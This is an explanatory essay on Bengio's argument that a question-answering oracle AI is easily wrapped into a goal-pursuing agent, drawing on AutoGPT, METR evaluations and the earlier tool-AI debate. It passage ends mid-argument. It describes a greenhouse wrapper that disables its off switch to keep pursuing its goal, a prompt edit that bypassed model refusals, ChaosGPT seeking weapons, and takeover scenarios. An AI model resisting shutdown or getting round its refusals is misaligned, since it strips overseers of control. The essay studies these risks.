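# Bengio's argument that a non-agentic AI is easily turned into an agent

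## What Bengio argued in May and June 2023

Yoshua Bengio is a professor of computer science at the Université de Montréal and the founder of Mila, a Quebec AI research institute. He shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning. In two texts on his website, *AI Scientists* (7 May 2023) and *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* (24 June 2023), he argued that people could make a superhuman AI (one that outperforms humans on a vast array of tasks) safe by building it only to answer questions. He also argued that this design would not be enough, because someone could easily write a program around the AI that makes it pursue goals.

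ChatGPT and GPT-4 had just led Bengio to shorten his estimate of when superhuman AI would arrive. He had expected it in 20 to 100 years, but in the FAQ he put it at 5 to 20 years. A month later, he told US senators in his *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023) that Hinton and LeCun had revised their estimates too.

In this argument, an *agent* is an AI system that chooses and carries out actions in pursuit of a goal. A *tool AI* gives a person information or plans but takes no action itself. An *oracle* is a tool AI that only answers questions. In a tomato greenhouse, for example, a tool AI might chart soil moisture and propose a watering schedule. An oracle would reply when the grower asks why the leaves are yellow. An agent with the goal of keeping the plants healthy would open the valves, order fertiliser and check the results.

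An agent with the goal of growing healthy tomatoes has a reason to stay switched on, because it cannot water them when it is off. Staying on would also help with almost any other goal. Subgoals like this are called *instrumental goals*, and they are a large part of why Bengio thinks superhuman agents are dangerous. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, a post of 22 May, Bengio (2023) imagined an AI that turns most of the planet into computing hardware because more computing power would help it do whatever people had asked.

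### An AI that explains and does not act

The May post starts with the difficulty of giving an agent a goal. People can state a goal in plain language, but they cannot be sure that the AI understands it as they do, or foresee the subgoals it will adopt. Bengio gives the example of an agent trying to cure cancer that adopts the subgoal of disrupting a molecular pathway tumours use to evade the immune system. In the original version of the post, he added that the same pathway might turn out to matter for human reproduction.

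To avoid the problem, Bengio proposed an AI without goals. This "AI Scientist" would be modelled on an idealised scientist who studies observations, forms theories that explain them and answers questions, but leaves action to other people.

For almost any set of observations, several theories remain possible. Bayesian inference is the mathematical rule for living with that. It gives each theory a starting probability, higher for simpler theories, and then raises or lowers it according to how well the theory accounts for the data. To answer a question, one works out what each theory implies and averages the results, weighting each theory by its probability. Statisticians call this average the posterior predictive:

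P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(answer | question, theory) × P(theory | data)

The sum runs over all the theories, and the vertical bar means "given". Suppose the yellow leaves have only two possible explanations, too much water or too little iron, and both start out equally probable. The grower's records are four times as likely under the water theory, so given those records, the water theory has a probability of 0.8 and the iron theory 0.2. The grower asks whether the leaves will recover within two weeks if she halves the watering. Recovery is 90% likely under the water theory and 10% likely under the iron theory, so the posterior predictive is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. A system that relied only on the water theory would answer 0.9, which is more confident than the records justify. Bengio suspects that today's leading AI systems have this fault, because their training can leave them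 relying on just one of the many theories that fit the data.

Nobody can compute the sum exactly for a realistic problem, because there are far too many theories. Bengio's plan was to train large neural networks to approximate it. A network can learn to produce theories one at a time, with probable ones appearing more often, or to give the averaged answer directly. He wrote that as the networks grow and train for longer, they are guaranteed to converge on the exact Bayesian answers. The guarantee holds in the limit and gives no figure for how close a network of a given size will come. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) still describes its claims of accuracy as asymptotic in data and computing power.

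No term in the formula stands for a goal. Training pushes the network towards the probabilities that the data support, regardless of what its users want to hear. Bengio concluded that people could benefit from such a system without first solving the alignment problem, which is how to make an AI's goals match what people want. He conceded that it could not wash the dishes, but said it could help find therapies, or materials that capture carbon dioxide. It could even suggest experiments, and people would decide whether to run them. "There will always be a human in the loop that makes the moral decision," he told Kathryn Mannie (2023) of Global News that June.

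*Annotated reply to Bengio's AI Scientists*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, preserves much of Bengio's original wording, which is more careful than the summary above. Bengio wrote that the system would be safe "if we limit our use" of it to modelling observations and answering questions about them. Users have to keep to this limit themselves, because nothing in the network's training enforces it. The commentary compares the proposal to tool AI and oracle AI and finds the same weakness in all of them, that people with bad aims can use good answers to do great harm. "Safe" here therefore means only that the AI will not pursue harmful ends of its own.

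### From oracle to agent

The May post does not mention AutoGPT or wrappers. Bengio ends it by warning that guidelines for safe AI would not stop ill-intentioned or unwitting people from building unsafe AI, especially if that gave them a military or market advantage. The unsafe AI in that warning is a separate machine, which somebody builds by ignoring the guidelines. In June, he described an unsafe machine whose main component is the safe one.

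In his post of 22 May 2023, Bengio wrote that large language models such as the one behind ChatGPT have little or no agency, but that people could turn them into goal-driven systems, as AutoGPT had shown. AutoGPT, released that spring, was an open-source wrapper, an ordinary program that repeatedly queries a model, carries out its answers as actions and feeds back the results. In an interview that year with The New Yorker Radio Hour, he stressed that anybody can make this conversion by giving ChatGPT the right instructions, without retraining it.

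The claim appears twice in the FAQ, which Bengio wrote as a dialogue with a sceptic. In answer 4 he explains why AI is riskier than earlier technologies that humanity has survived. He says the risk of a technology depends on its power, its autonomy and how many people can get hold of it, and that people can "easily" add autonomy to AI by turning a system like ChatGPT into one with agency and goals.

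Answer 8 has the full argument. The sceptic suggests that a superhuman AI instructed not to harm humanity would understand the instruction, so alignment is not a problem. Bengio replies that understanding what people want is different from doing it. He allows an exception if people are willing to give up agency in the AI. He is "quite confident" that they could then build superhuman oracles that are useful and safe, because such oracles would have no goals and no intention of preserving themselves. But he adds that "conceptually it would not be difficult to write a wrapper around such a system", and the result would be an autonomous AI that consults the oracle on how to achieve its own goals. AutoGPT did this with ChatGPT as the oracle, and it was harmless only because ChatGPT was not smarter than people.

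Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. A superhuman oracle without goals can be useful and safe.
2. A wrapper that makes such an oracle into an agent is easy to write.
3. Unless something prevents it, someone will write one.
4. Therefore a safe design does not suffice, and society must also keep people from departing from it.

The steps leave out the premise that the resulting agent would be dangerous. Bengio supports it elsewhere in the FAQ by appealing to instrumental goals. An agent with almost any goal is more likely to achieve it if it survives and gains power and knowledge, and a superhuman agent would be good at doing these things.

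Bengio wavers on whether a safe oracle is possible. He is "quite confident" in answer 8, but in answer 13, where the sceptic proposes to program AIs as tools, he describes the same Bayesian question answerer and calls it "an open research problem" that nobody yet knows how to solve reliably. The two answers are compatible if he means that researchers will probably find a method they do not have today, but someone who reads only answer 8 will think a safe oracle is much closer than answer 13 suggests. His conclusion that a safe design is not enough holds in either case, because if nobody can build a safe oracle, there is no safe design at all. Answer 8 in effect grants the sceptic that the engineering will succeed and argues that more would still need to be done.

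Unusually for an argument about superhuman AI, Bengio's claim that a wrapper is easy to write has a working example: AutoGPT, a wrapper around ChatGPT. The example is imperfect because ChatGPT is not the kind of oracle he proposes. Its makers trained it partly on human approval, which he complains in answer 8 rewards pleasing people over telling them the truth. AutoGPT shows that a program can get actions out of a system that only produces text. It is natural to infer that the same holds for a system that produces probabilities, but AutoGPT does not show this. The word "conceptually" also leaves room for practical problems that an experiment with ChatGPT would not reveal.

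That someone will write the wrapper is a claim about people, and answer 8 does not argue for it. The support comes from other answers. History has plenty of people who set out to do terrible things, Bengio writes in answer 5, and a few of them with access to a dangerous technology would be enough. He mentions Chaos-GPT, a joke project in which somebody instructed an AI to destroy humanity. Others may be greedy, or honestly mistaken about the danger. At the head of the FAQ he invites readers to put numbers on all this, with a formula for the risk of catastrophe if regulation stays as it is:

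risk = P(A) × (1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))) × (1 − P(D))

A is the event that, within ten years, people know how to build a superhuman AI at a price a midsize company can afford. B is that someone deliberately gives such an AI a catastrophic goal. C is that someone instructs it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned. A careless wrapper would fall under C. D is that existing defences protect us anyway. The middle factor is the chance that at least one of B and C happens, assuming they are independent. Bengio gives no values for these probabilities, but if B and C each have a probability of one half, the middle factor is 0.75.

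This part of the argument requires only one reckless or hostile person. In his 22 May post, Bengio also argued more broadly that competition between companies and between armies will favour more autonomous AI. If he is right, wrappers will be not only possible but common. The narrower argument could hold even if the broader one is wrong, because the person described in answer 8 would still exist if most firms were content with oracles.

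### The revised May post

Bengio published *AI Scientists* on 7 May 2023 and had revised it by 21 May 2025, the date of a stored copy. The revised text now on his website still carries the original date. A LessWrong user copied the original text on 8 May 2023, and Mannie quoted from it that June.

In the original, AI Scientists devote themselves to "theory building and question answering", and both activities count as safe. In the revision they only generate theories, and another neural network, which Bengio calls the "AI Agent", answers questions. In the formula for the posterior predictive, the AI Scientist supplies P(theory | data), on the right-hand side, and the AI Agent estimates the left-hand side, P(answer | question, data). He chose the name because people can use the answers to act. The formula contains no goal, but someone can introduce one by asking how to achieve it. If the question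 also contains fresh measurements from the world, the answer can direct the next action. In the greenhouse, the question would include this morning's moisture readings and the aim of green leaves, and the answer would set the valve.

The revision is a large concession, because the system that Bengio first presented as safe is now named after what people might turn it into. By the definitions used here, it is still an oracle, since it carries out nothing until somebody connects it to the valve. Bengio calls only the theory generator the "safest kind of AI", and he compares it to a human scientist in pure physics who never does an experiment.

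This would close the gap only if a theory generator were hard to turn into a question answerer, but Bengio explains in the same passage how to do it, by training the second network with the AI Scientist as its only teacher. A cruder method needs no second network: one can draw ten theories about the yellow leaves from the generator, about eight of which will attribute them to the water, work out what each implies for the grower's question, and average the results. Turning a theory generator into an agent therefore takes one more step than turning an oracle into one. That step may take substantial resources, because training a large network requires computing power, and extracting a prediction from a theory as long as a scientific paper also takes work. Bengio doesn't estimate how much either would require. Anyone who can complete the step has the oracle of answer 8 and needs only the wrapper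 to make it an agent.

Scaling back the proposal also makes it less attractive. A doctor who wants to know which therapy will help a patient could get an answer from the original AI Scientist, but would get only theories to read from the revised one.

Bengio has since dropped the distinction. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) uses the name Scientist AI for the theory generator and the question answerer together, and counts both as non-agentic. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues place any agency the system needs in "explicit scaffolding", meaning a wrapper whose code people can inspect. Their guarantees do not rule out using the predictor inside an agent, and their proofs do not cover deliberate misuse. *AI Safety* (2026) describes the same arrangement, in which a scaffold receives the goal, makes the plan and might propose an action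 such as deploying a software patch.

By April 2026, Bengio was treating the conversion as an advantage. In an interview with 80,000 Hours (2026), *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*, he explained that one can ask an honest predictor how likely an action is to achieve a user's goal and a safety goal, and that "you can actually just produce a policy out of it". A policy is a rule for choosing actions. He believes an agent built on these principles can keep the predictor's safety guarantees.

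## How a wrapper turns a question-answering system into an agent

Toran Bruce Richards, a software developer, released AutoGPT on 30 March 2023. A user gave it a goal in plain English, and it could search the web, write files and run code to pursue it. GPT-4, the OpenAI model it queried, could only take in and return text.

AutoGPT had many features, but the part that makes an agent fits in a few lines. This is a version for the greenhouse:

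```
goal   = "keep the tomato plants healthy until September"
tools  = "read_sensor, open_valve, order_supplies"
memory = ""

repeat:
    question = goal + tools + memory + "What is the next action?"
    answer   = model(question)
    action   = find_action(answer)
    if action is "finished": stop
    result   = run(action)
    memory   = memory + action + result
```

On the first pass the memory is empty, so the question contains only the goal and the list of tools. Suppose the model's answer is to read the soil sensor. The wrapper finds that command in the text, runs it and gets a moisture reading of 18%. It adds the command and the reading to its memory and queries the model again. The question now includes the reading, and this time the answer is to open the valve for ten minutes.

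The goal is in the first line, which is part of the wrapper. Changing that line to "kill the tomato plants" gives the agent the opposite aim without any change to the model. All of the system's knowledge about tomatoes is in the model, which the wrapper calls in a single line. The model alone stops after answering one question, and the wrapper alone can't work out how to pursue its goal. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a paper from the AI evaluation non-profit METR, therefore counts the model and the scaffold together as the agent. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, described a "master" program of this kind well before AutoGPT existed.

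A working wrapper need not be much longer than the sketch. The core loop of mini-SWE-agent, a wrapper for programming tasks, has about 100 lines (Gulati, 2025, *Notes on mini-swe-agent*). The wrapper's only tool is a command line, through which a program can do most of what a person can do at a computer. It finds each command by searching the model's reply, so it works with any system that can write a command as text, even one with no special feature for using tools.

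By default, AutoGPT waited for the user's approval before each command, which made it close to a tool AI. An option called continuous mode removed this step, so a user could turn the tool into an agent by changing one setting.

### Truthful answers and harmful plans

A system built on Bengio's oracle could be unsafe even though the oracle itself would answer truthfully and have no goals. "What would achieve this goal?" is a factual question, and its true answer can be a harmful action.

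Suppose the greenhouse wrapper uses an oracle that gives only probabilities. The wrapper lists some possible actions, gets the probability that the plants will be healthy in September for each one, and carries out the action with the highest probability. The plants have a 95% chance of being healthy if the controller runs all summer and a 30% chance if the grower switches it off, and there is a 10% chance that she does. For ordinary watering, the oracle's answer is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.885. For watering and disabling the off switch, it is 0.95, so the wrapper disables the switch.

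Both answers are correct, and the oracle has no goal of keeping the controller on. The instrumental goal of avoiding shutdown comes from the wrapper's rule of picking the largest number. This partly supports the unstated premise in Bengio's argument that the agent would be dangerous. The danger still depends on how good the oracle's predictions are and which actions the wrapper can take, since a wrapper that can only open and close a valve can't disable anything.

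The wrapper's author could add a second question, about whether an action would cause harm, and block the action if the answer is yes. That protects people from careless authors who use the standard version, but not from authors who leave the question out.

Companies train their commercial language models to refuse unethical requests, but this has been weak protection against someone who controls the wrapper. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) ran into such refusals when they tested agents for *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*. They replaced the sentence "I cannot complete this task" with "I will make a plan to accomplish this task" and let the model continue from there, which usually overcame the refusal. An oracle like Bengio's would have no trained refusals to overcome.

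### How errors add up

Writing the loop is easy, but that doesn't mean the resulting agent will achieve anything. Suppose a task takes n steps, all of which must succeed, and each succeeds with probability p regardless of the others. The whole task then succeeds with probability pⁿ:

| Success rate per step | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% |

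The wrapper is the same in every row. A model that gets 95% of single questions right looks nearly as good as one that gets 99% right, but in the loop, the first has an even chance of finishing a task of about 14 steps, while the second has the same chance of finishing one of about 69. Cutting the error rate to a fifth lets the model finish tasks about five times as long with the same chance of success. This is why a wrapper that accomplishes little with one model can become a capable agent with a better one.

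The formula leaves out recovery from errors. A wrapper feeds results back to the model, which can then notice that a command failed and try another. If an agent with a 95% success rate per step repairs four out of five of its errors, only 1% of steps remain wrong, and its chance of finishing 20 steps rises from 36% to 82%. Feedback can also do harm, because the wrapper stores errors the model doesn't notice and includes them in every later question.

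Steps are not really independent either. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take human experts between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR plans six runs of each task. If each run were a fair coin toss, all six would agree on only about 3% of the tasks, not on two thirds. Much of the failure therefore comes from particular things the model cannot do, which trying again will not fix. The table shows why reliability matters so much, but it is a poor guide to how a given agent will do on a given task.

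### Agents in 2023

AutoGPT often repeated the same actions or lost track of what it was doing, and users soon learned not to expect much from it. ChaosGPT, the joke project that Bengio mentions, was AutoGPT running in continuous mode, without a human check, with destroying humanity among its goals. It searched the web for powerful weapons, found the Tsar Bomba, a Soviet hydrogen bomb, and posted about it on Twitter. Someone had been willing to set this up within days of AutoGPT's release. Bengio asked what the same instruction might do in five or ten years.

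Kinniment and colleagues at ARC Evals, which later became METR, ran more systematic tests. They built four agents from versions of GPT-4 and Claude. The simplest wrapper let the model reason in writing and run commands. The others also let it browse the web and hand parts of a task to new copies of itself. Each agent attempted 12 tasks, for 48 runs in all. The tasks ranged from finding a password in a set of files to stealing a consenting student's login with a fake email.

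The agents completed only the easiest tasks. They often produced plausible plans and carried out many of the steps, but consistently failed to get past difficulties on the complex tasks. In the email task, one agent took over a hundred actions with almost no human help. The loop ran as intended, but early on the agent researched a different person with the same name as the student, so it wrote an email tailored to the wrong person.

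Other tests of the time gave similar results. *Evaluating Large Language Models* (2023), a survey of the field, reports that the best agent based on GPT-4 succeeded 10.59% of the time on WebArena, a set of tasks on working copies of websites. In 2023, then, a wrapper could easily turn a model into an agent, but usually not a competent one. Kinniment and colleagues warned that their results set no upper limit on what a model could do, because someone might build a better wrapper around the same model or train it further. They expected further training to produce much better agents.

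### Better wrappers or better models

Agents have improved greatly since then. METR tracks them by their *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the agent completes half the time. In August 2025, METR measured GPT-5's time horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. By May 2026, it was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were still growing fast and becoming harder to measure. METR's original measurements had shown the time horizon doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. In the table's simple model,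 the rate of unrepaired errors per step must fall by about half for the time horizon to double.

Better wrappers could in principle explain this, since companies have put a lot of work into them. METR (2026) tested the idea in February by running each model in both a general-purpose wrapper and the one its maker sells. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code and in ReAct, a bare loop in which the model takes an action, sees the result and repeats. It ran GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex and in Triframe, METR's own wrapper, in which some copies of the model propose actions and others rate them.

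To check whether the differences were due to luck, METR recalculated the results on many random resamples of the data. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, about what one would expect if they were equally good. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, but this difference was not statistically significant either. Quadrupling the amount of text that Claude Code could process barely changed its result. The elaborate wrappers also had some trouble working alone. For example, GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering further help, even though there was no user.

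The test could have missed a moderate difference because METR's measurements are imprecise. In January, for example, METR (2026) estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. METR also used GPT-5 instead of the version that OpenAI had tuned for Codex.

Changing the model while keeping the wrapper fixed makes a much larger difference. *DeepSWE* is a set of programming tasks written from scratch so that models are less likely to have seen the solutions in training. Every model runs in mini-SWE-agent and attempts the full set four times, according to Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the results. On the May 2026 leaderboard, Gemini 3 Flash passed 5% of attempts and GPT-5.5 passed 70%. SWE-bench, an older collection of real software problems, also uses mini-SWE-agent to compare models directly.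 Claude Opus 4.7 solved 82% of these problems with mini-SWE-agent on a 2026 leaderboard kept by Vals AI, a company that tests models.

*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a post on LessWrong, argues that much of the recent gain in practical usefulness came from the wrappers Claude Code and Codex, and complains that METR does not test models inside them. METR did test models inside them in its February comparison, but the argument about usefulness may still be right. METR's tasks are self-contained and involve no user, whereas programmers mostly use these products while checking and correcting the work. The unattended case is the important one for Bengio's argument, and in that case a short loop has done about as well as an expensive product.

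### Does the agency come from the wrapper or from training?

These results show that a simple wrapper is enough to turn today's models into agents. They are weaker evidence that one would be enough for an oracle, because companies have trained today's models to act.

AutoGPT may have given tools to a system that already had some agency, rather than turning a non-agent into an agent. OpenAI had tuned ChatGPT and GPT-4 with reinforcement learning, which scores a model's outputs and makes high-scoring ones more likely. Bengio writes in answer 1 of the FAQ that most reinforcement learning systems already have goals.

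The objection is stronger for later models, which have had far more of this training, much of it on tasks that require running commands and fixing errors. A wrapper of 100 lines may be enough now because the model does work that once required an elaborate wrapper. The gap between 5% and 70% on DeepSWE could then reflect training in how to act, as well as differences in knowledge. An oracle trained only to give accurate probabilities might know as much as GPT-5.5 and still do badly in the same loop.

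METR's latest results give this some support. Reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check success, according to Newsroom America. Progress has been weaker on tasks that need judgment. When METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. We would expect this if competent action depended heavily on training with checkable rewards. But the models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which is plain question answering. They may therefore be weak at judgment in general rather than at acting.

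The main reply to the objection is that a model can learn to imitate agents without any reinforcement learning. Much of the text that models learn from comes from people pursuing goals, and it includes plans, instructions, and records of commands with their results. To predict the next line of such a record, a model has to predict what a person with that goal would do next. A wrapper's question also gives a goal and the actions so far, and the model continues it. In June 2020, OpenAI first offered outsiders access to GPT-3, which it had trained only to predict text. Within weeks, somebody had connected it to a command line and tried to make it run by itself.

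That experiment shows that a pure text predictor can serve as the model in the loop, although GPT-3 made far too many mistakes to get through a long task. If the objection is that a wrapper needs a model with goals of its own, it is wrong, but a model with such goals may still make a much better agent.

Bengio's oracle would estimate what is true, whereas GPT-3 predicts what people write. A wrapper could still use the oracle to imitate people by asking it which command a skilled engineer would type next. The resulting agent would be about as capable as the engineers it imitates, which might be dangerous enough if it runs fast and can be copied cheaply.

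To go beyond human skill, the wrapper could ask how likely each possible action is to achieve the goal, as in the greenhouse. This takes more computation. With ten options at each of 20 steps, a wrapper that settles each step before considering the next asks 200 questions. Checking every complete plan would be infeasible, because there are 10²⁰ of them. The step-by-step method works only if the oracle can judge an early action by its distant results, which depend on what the wrapper does later. Somebody also has to supply the list of options. These are practical difficulties, which Bengio's "conceptually" allows for. They don't make the conversion impossible, and a superhuman oracle might handle them all well.

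An experiment could separate the wrapper's contribution from that of training. Researchers would take one model at three stages of training: after it has learned only to predict text, after tuning to follow instructions, and after reinforcement learning on tasks that require action. They would run each version in a bare loop and in an elaborate wrapper, with the same tasks and computing budget. They would also give each version a question-answering test, since later training can add knowledge as well as skill in acting. If the text predictor in the elaborate wrapper did nearly as well as the final model, the wrapper would be supplying most of what an agent needs. If it answered the questions equally well but failed at the tasks, the missing part would be the later training. The comparisons by METR and DeepSWE do not settle this, because each of METR's pairs varies only the wrapper, and DeepSWE's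 models differ in both knowledge and training.

The experiment should also measure how much training it takes to close any gap. Bengio told The New Yorker Radio Hour that conversion needs no retraining, and a large gap would count against that. But if short, cheap training were enough, anyone with a copy of the oracle's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) could still convert it. If conversion did require training, a company that kept the weights private and only let outsiders ask questions would have some protection, which it would lack if a wrapper alone were enough.

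## The earlier debate over tool AI

Holden Karnofsky and Jaan Tallinn discussed most of Bengio's later argument in 2011. Karnofsky had co-founded GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and was considering whether to recommend the Singularity Institute, a small non-profit that worked on the dangers of superhuman AI. Tallinn supported the institute. Their record of the discussion, *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (2011), starts with a phone call and continues with six weeks of emails.

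Karnofsky did not see why a superhuman AI had to act at all, since a program that can predict the results of different actions could report its predictions without acting on them. On 13 May, Tallinn replied that such an oracle would be unstable, because disaster would follow once somebody, on purpose or through a bug, connected it to a "trivial 'master' program" with a measurable goal. He imagined a program that repeatedly queries the oracle about which data packets to send to the internet to minimise the oxygen in the atmosphere. On 15 May he added that the master program could also query the oracle for improvements to the oracle's own code and install them.

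Karnofsky agreed that the oracle would be enormously dangerous, but he worried more about a person using its answers to take over the world. He compared the system to Google Maps, which proposes a route and leaves the driving to you. Hooking up your car to it as a "master", he wrote on 15 May, is "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". Three days later he sketched the program he had in mind, which he called the Google Maps AGI (artificial general intelligence). In outline:

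```
goal = what the user wants
for each possible action:
    outcome = predict(action, data)
    score   = how well the outcome meets the goal
best = the action with the highest score
report(best)
```

Only the prediction step requires superhuman ability. If a programmer changes the last line to `execute(best)`, the program carries out the action itself, which makes it an agent. Karnofsky's sketch keeps the data fixed, so the agent would also need a loop that adds new observations before it could respond to the results of its actions.

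On 25 May, Tallinn asked whether Karnofsky agreed that adding such a loop was "rather trivial". Karnofsky answered the next day, "Probably though not definitely." His only doubt was about how much the agent would achieve, since a program that just sends data packets might accomplish less than an able-bodied person with plenty of money. Within eleven days, he had largely given up the claim that the conversion was not easy.

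He still maintained that it was not tempting. He wrote that a greedy owner would ask the system for a plan to take control of the world and carry out the plan himself. The owner would strongly want to avoid letting the AI loose, especially if he had read the Singularity Institute's warnings. This is a reasonable objection to the third step of Bengio's argument, that someone will write the wrapper, but it assumes that the owner understands the danger and wants to survive. Bengio's examples include people who are honestly mistaken and people who want a catastrophe.

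At the end of the exchange, Tallinn summarised Karnofsky as more than 99% confident that the first AGI would be a tool of this kind, that it would have no harmful side effects, and that nobody would use it to create another kind of AGI. Tallinn's own confidence was probably below 1%. Karnofsky said the summary was not exactly his position but might be close enough. He thought they disagreed less about computer science than about philosophy and how people would use such an AI.

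### Karnofsky's case for tools

On 11 May 2012, Karnofsky explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why GiveWell would not recommend the institute. One of his main objections was that it ignored the difference between tools and agents. Both calculate which action would best achieve a goal. A tool then summarises the calculation for its user, while an agent executes the action. Watson, IBM's quiz program, acted as an agent when it answered questions aloud on television, but it could have worked as a tool by displaying its top candidate answers with a score for each.

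Programmers can separate the two steps in nearly all existing software, and Karnofsky expected the same of a superhuman AI. He distinguished his tool from what the institute called an oracle, which he understood as an agent locked in a box. A tool, like Bengio's oracle, would have no goals and so no reason to deceive anyone. Karnofsky was optimistic because a programmer can leave out the instruction to execute, but Bengio worries that somebody else can put it back.

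Some people had told Karnofsky, the best-known defender of tool AI, that developers would build agents anyway to gain power before their rivals did. He replied that such a developer would be ignoring conventional wisdom about safety out of "shortsighted greed", and would be unlikely to slow down to use the institute's theories about giving AI safe goals. He thought the appropriate response would be "security measures aiming to stop humans from launching unsafe agent-AIs". He therefore accepted that a safe design might not be enough, though he gave the point one sentence and did not say what the measures would be. Bengio reached a similar conclusion in 2023.

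### Yudkowsky's reply and Karnofsky's change of mind

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, answered in June 2012 with *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*. He argued, without relying on the master program, that a planning oracle is dangerous even if nobody converts it into an agent.

Karnofsky's sketch scores every possible action, which no computer could do for a realistic problem. A real system would search for a good plan, and the plan it found would depend on the search method as well as on the user's goal. The last line, `report(best)`, raises another difficulty. If the oracle proposes a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer, people may be unable to check that the protein folds as predicted. The designers could require explanations that users understand, but then the program would be choosing its words for their effect on the reader.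 In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the program replies that he will soon die of it whatever he does. The patient then kills himself, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

The example requires a program that chooses its report for the effects the report will have. Bengio's design is meant to avoid this by rewarding only accuracy, but the problem of checking a plan remains. A grower who follows a plan she cannot judge carries it out just as the wrapper would, so separating reporting from executing gives her little protection.

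In the comments, Karnofsky suggested AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent, as a test case. He said a programmer could compute AIXI's plan, print it in readable form, let people ask about its effects, and adjust the goal until the plan looked safe. Yudkowsky answered that AIXI makes its predictions by combining a huge number of programs, and nobody knows what the parts of those programs represent. He also pointed out that AIXI's goal can refer only to its sensory data, so a programmer can't give it a goal about the outside world.

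Yudkowsky also disputed Karnofsky's account of ordinary software. A car applies stability control without the driver's approval, and a trading program places orders in microseconds. He argued that people notice the software that requires their input, but most software acts without it, because getting that input would take too much time or effort or add too little.

Four years later, in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that he had once thought the distinction between tools and agents was a likely reason AI experts seemed unworried. In a longer account, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years* (2016), he wrote that he later saw no AI researchers make a similar argument, which made him doubt that the distinction mattered. He had also learned more about machine learning. Reinforcement learning seemed to make an effective agent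 much easier to build than an effective tool, and modern neural networks made it extremely hard to see how a system reaches its answers. He still thought tools had some potential.

These reasons concern which kind of system developers can build and whether its users can understand it. Events soon supported his earlier view on the first point, since GPT-3 was a text predictor before anyone tried to make it into an agent. None of the reasons concerns Tallinn's master program.

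### Gwern's argument that agents will win

Bengio's *AI Scientists* post of May 2023 cites nothing from this debate, but readers on LessWrong made the connection. One called the proposal very similar in structure to the old proposals for tool AI and recommended an essay by the independent writer Gwern Branwen as the best response. Another said that turning Bengio's AI into an agent might be as easy as building something like AutoGPT with it as a component.

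In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern argues that agents will displace tools because agents are worth more and become more intelligent. He quotes Karnofsky's 2012 essay at length but misdates it to May 2013.

The economic argument rests on Amdahl's law, which limits how much a process can gain from speeding up one of its parts. Gwern's example is a trading system in which a human overseer accounts for half the time that each decision takes. Even an infinitely fast program could then only double the system's speed. Suppose that the person and the program each start out taking one second:

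| Program's time | Total with the person | Total without | Gain from removing the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 2 seconds | 1 second | 2 times faster |
| 0.1 seconds | 1.1 seconds | 0.1 seconds | 11 times faster |
| 0.01 seconds | 1.01 seconds | 0.01 seconds | 101 times faster |

As the program improves, its owner loses more by keeping the person. People can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where humans play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. Later they mainly picked among the computer's suggestions. By Gwern's account, human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick, increasingly decided games from about 2007.

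The size of the gain depends on the work. If a new therapy takes ten years to develop and people spend one month of it studying an oracle's answers, removing people from that step saves less than 1% of the time. Most of the uses Bengio proposed for his AI Scientist are similarly slow, so agents would have a much smaller advantage there unless they also took over the laboratory work. Gwern acknowledges that regulation or fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, "but the pressure will always be there".

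#### Do agents learn better?

Gwern's second argument is that a system learns faster if it can choose what to learn from. Suppose a grower wants to find the soil moisture below which her plants wilt, to within one percentage point. She would need about a hundred tests at random moisture levels, but only seven if she always tests the middle of the remaining range. To get within a tenth of a point, she would need roughly a thousand random tests, or ten chosen this way. Gwern also cites AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which reached professional level by learning to predict human moves and became superhuman by playing against itself.

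However, choosing a test is different from carrying it out. Karnofsky had already argued in 2012 that a tool can recommend which data to collect and leave the collecting to people. The grower loses some time that way, but that objection is the economic argument again. Several of Gwern's other examples involve no action in the world. He counts attention as a kind of action. Attention is a mechanism by which a neural network gives more weight to some parts of its input, and GPT-3 uses it but only predicts text. AlphaGo played its practice games inside a computer, and the finished program could recommend moves to a person.

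The argument is stronger for skills that nobody can simulate. In his emails to Tallinn, Karnofsky accepted that a program could learn chess by trial and error, because programmers know the rules, but thought learning general intelligence this way would require a perfect simulation of the real world. If he was right, an AI that needs practice to become generally intelligent has to practice by acting in the real world.

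Gwern also gives a "trivial proof" that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can choose to do nothing except answer questions, so the set of possible agents includes every tool:

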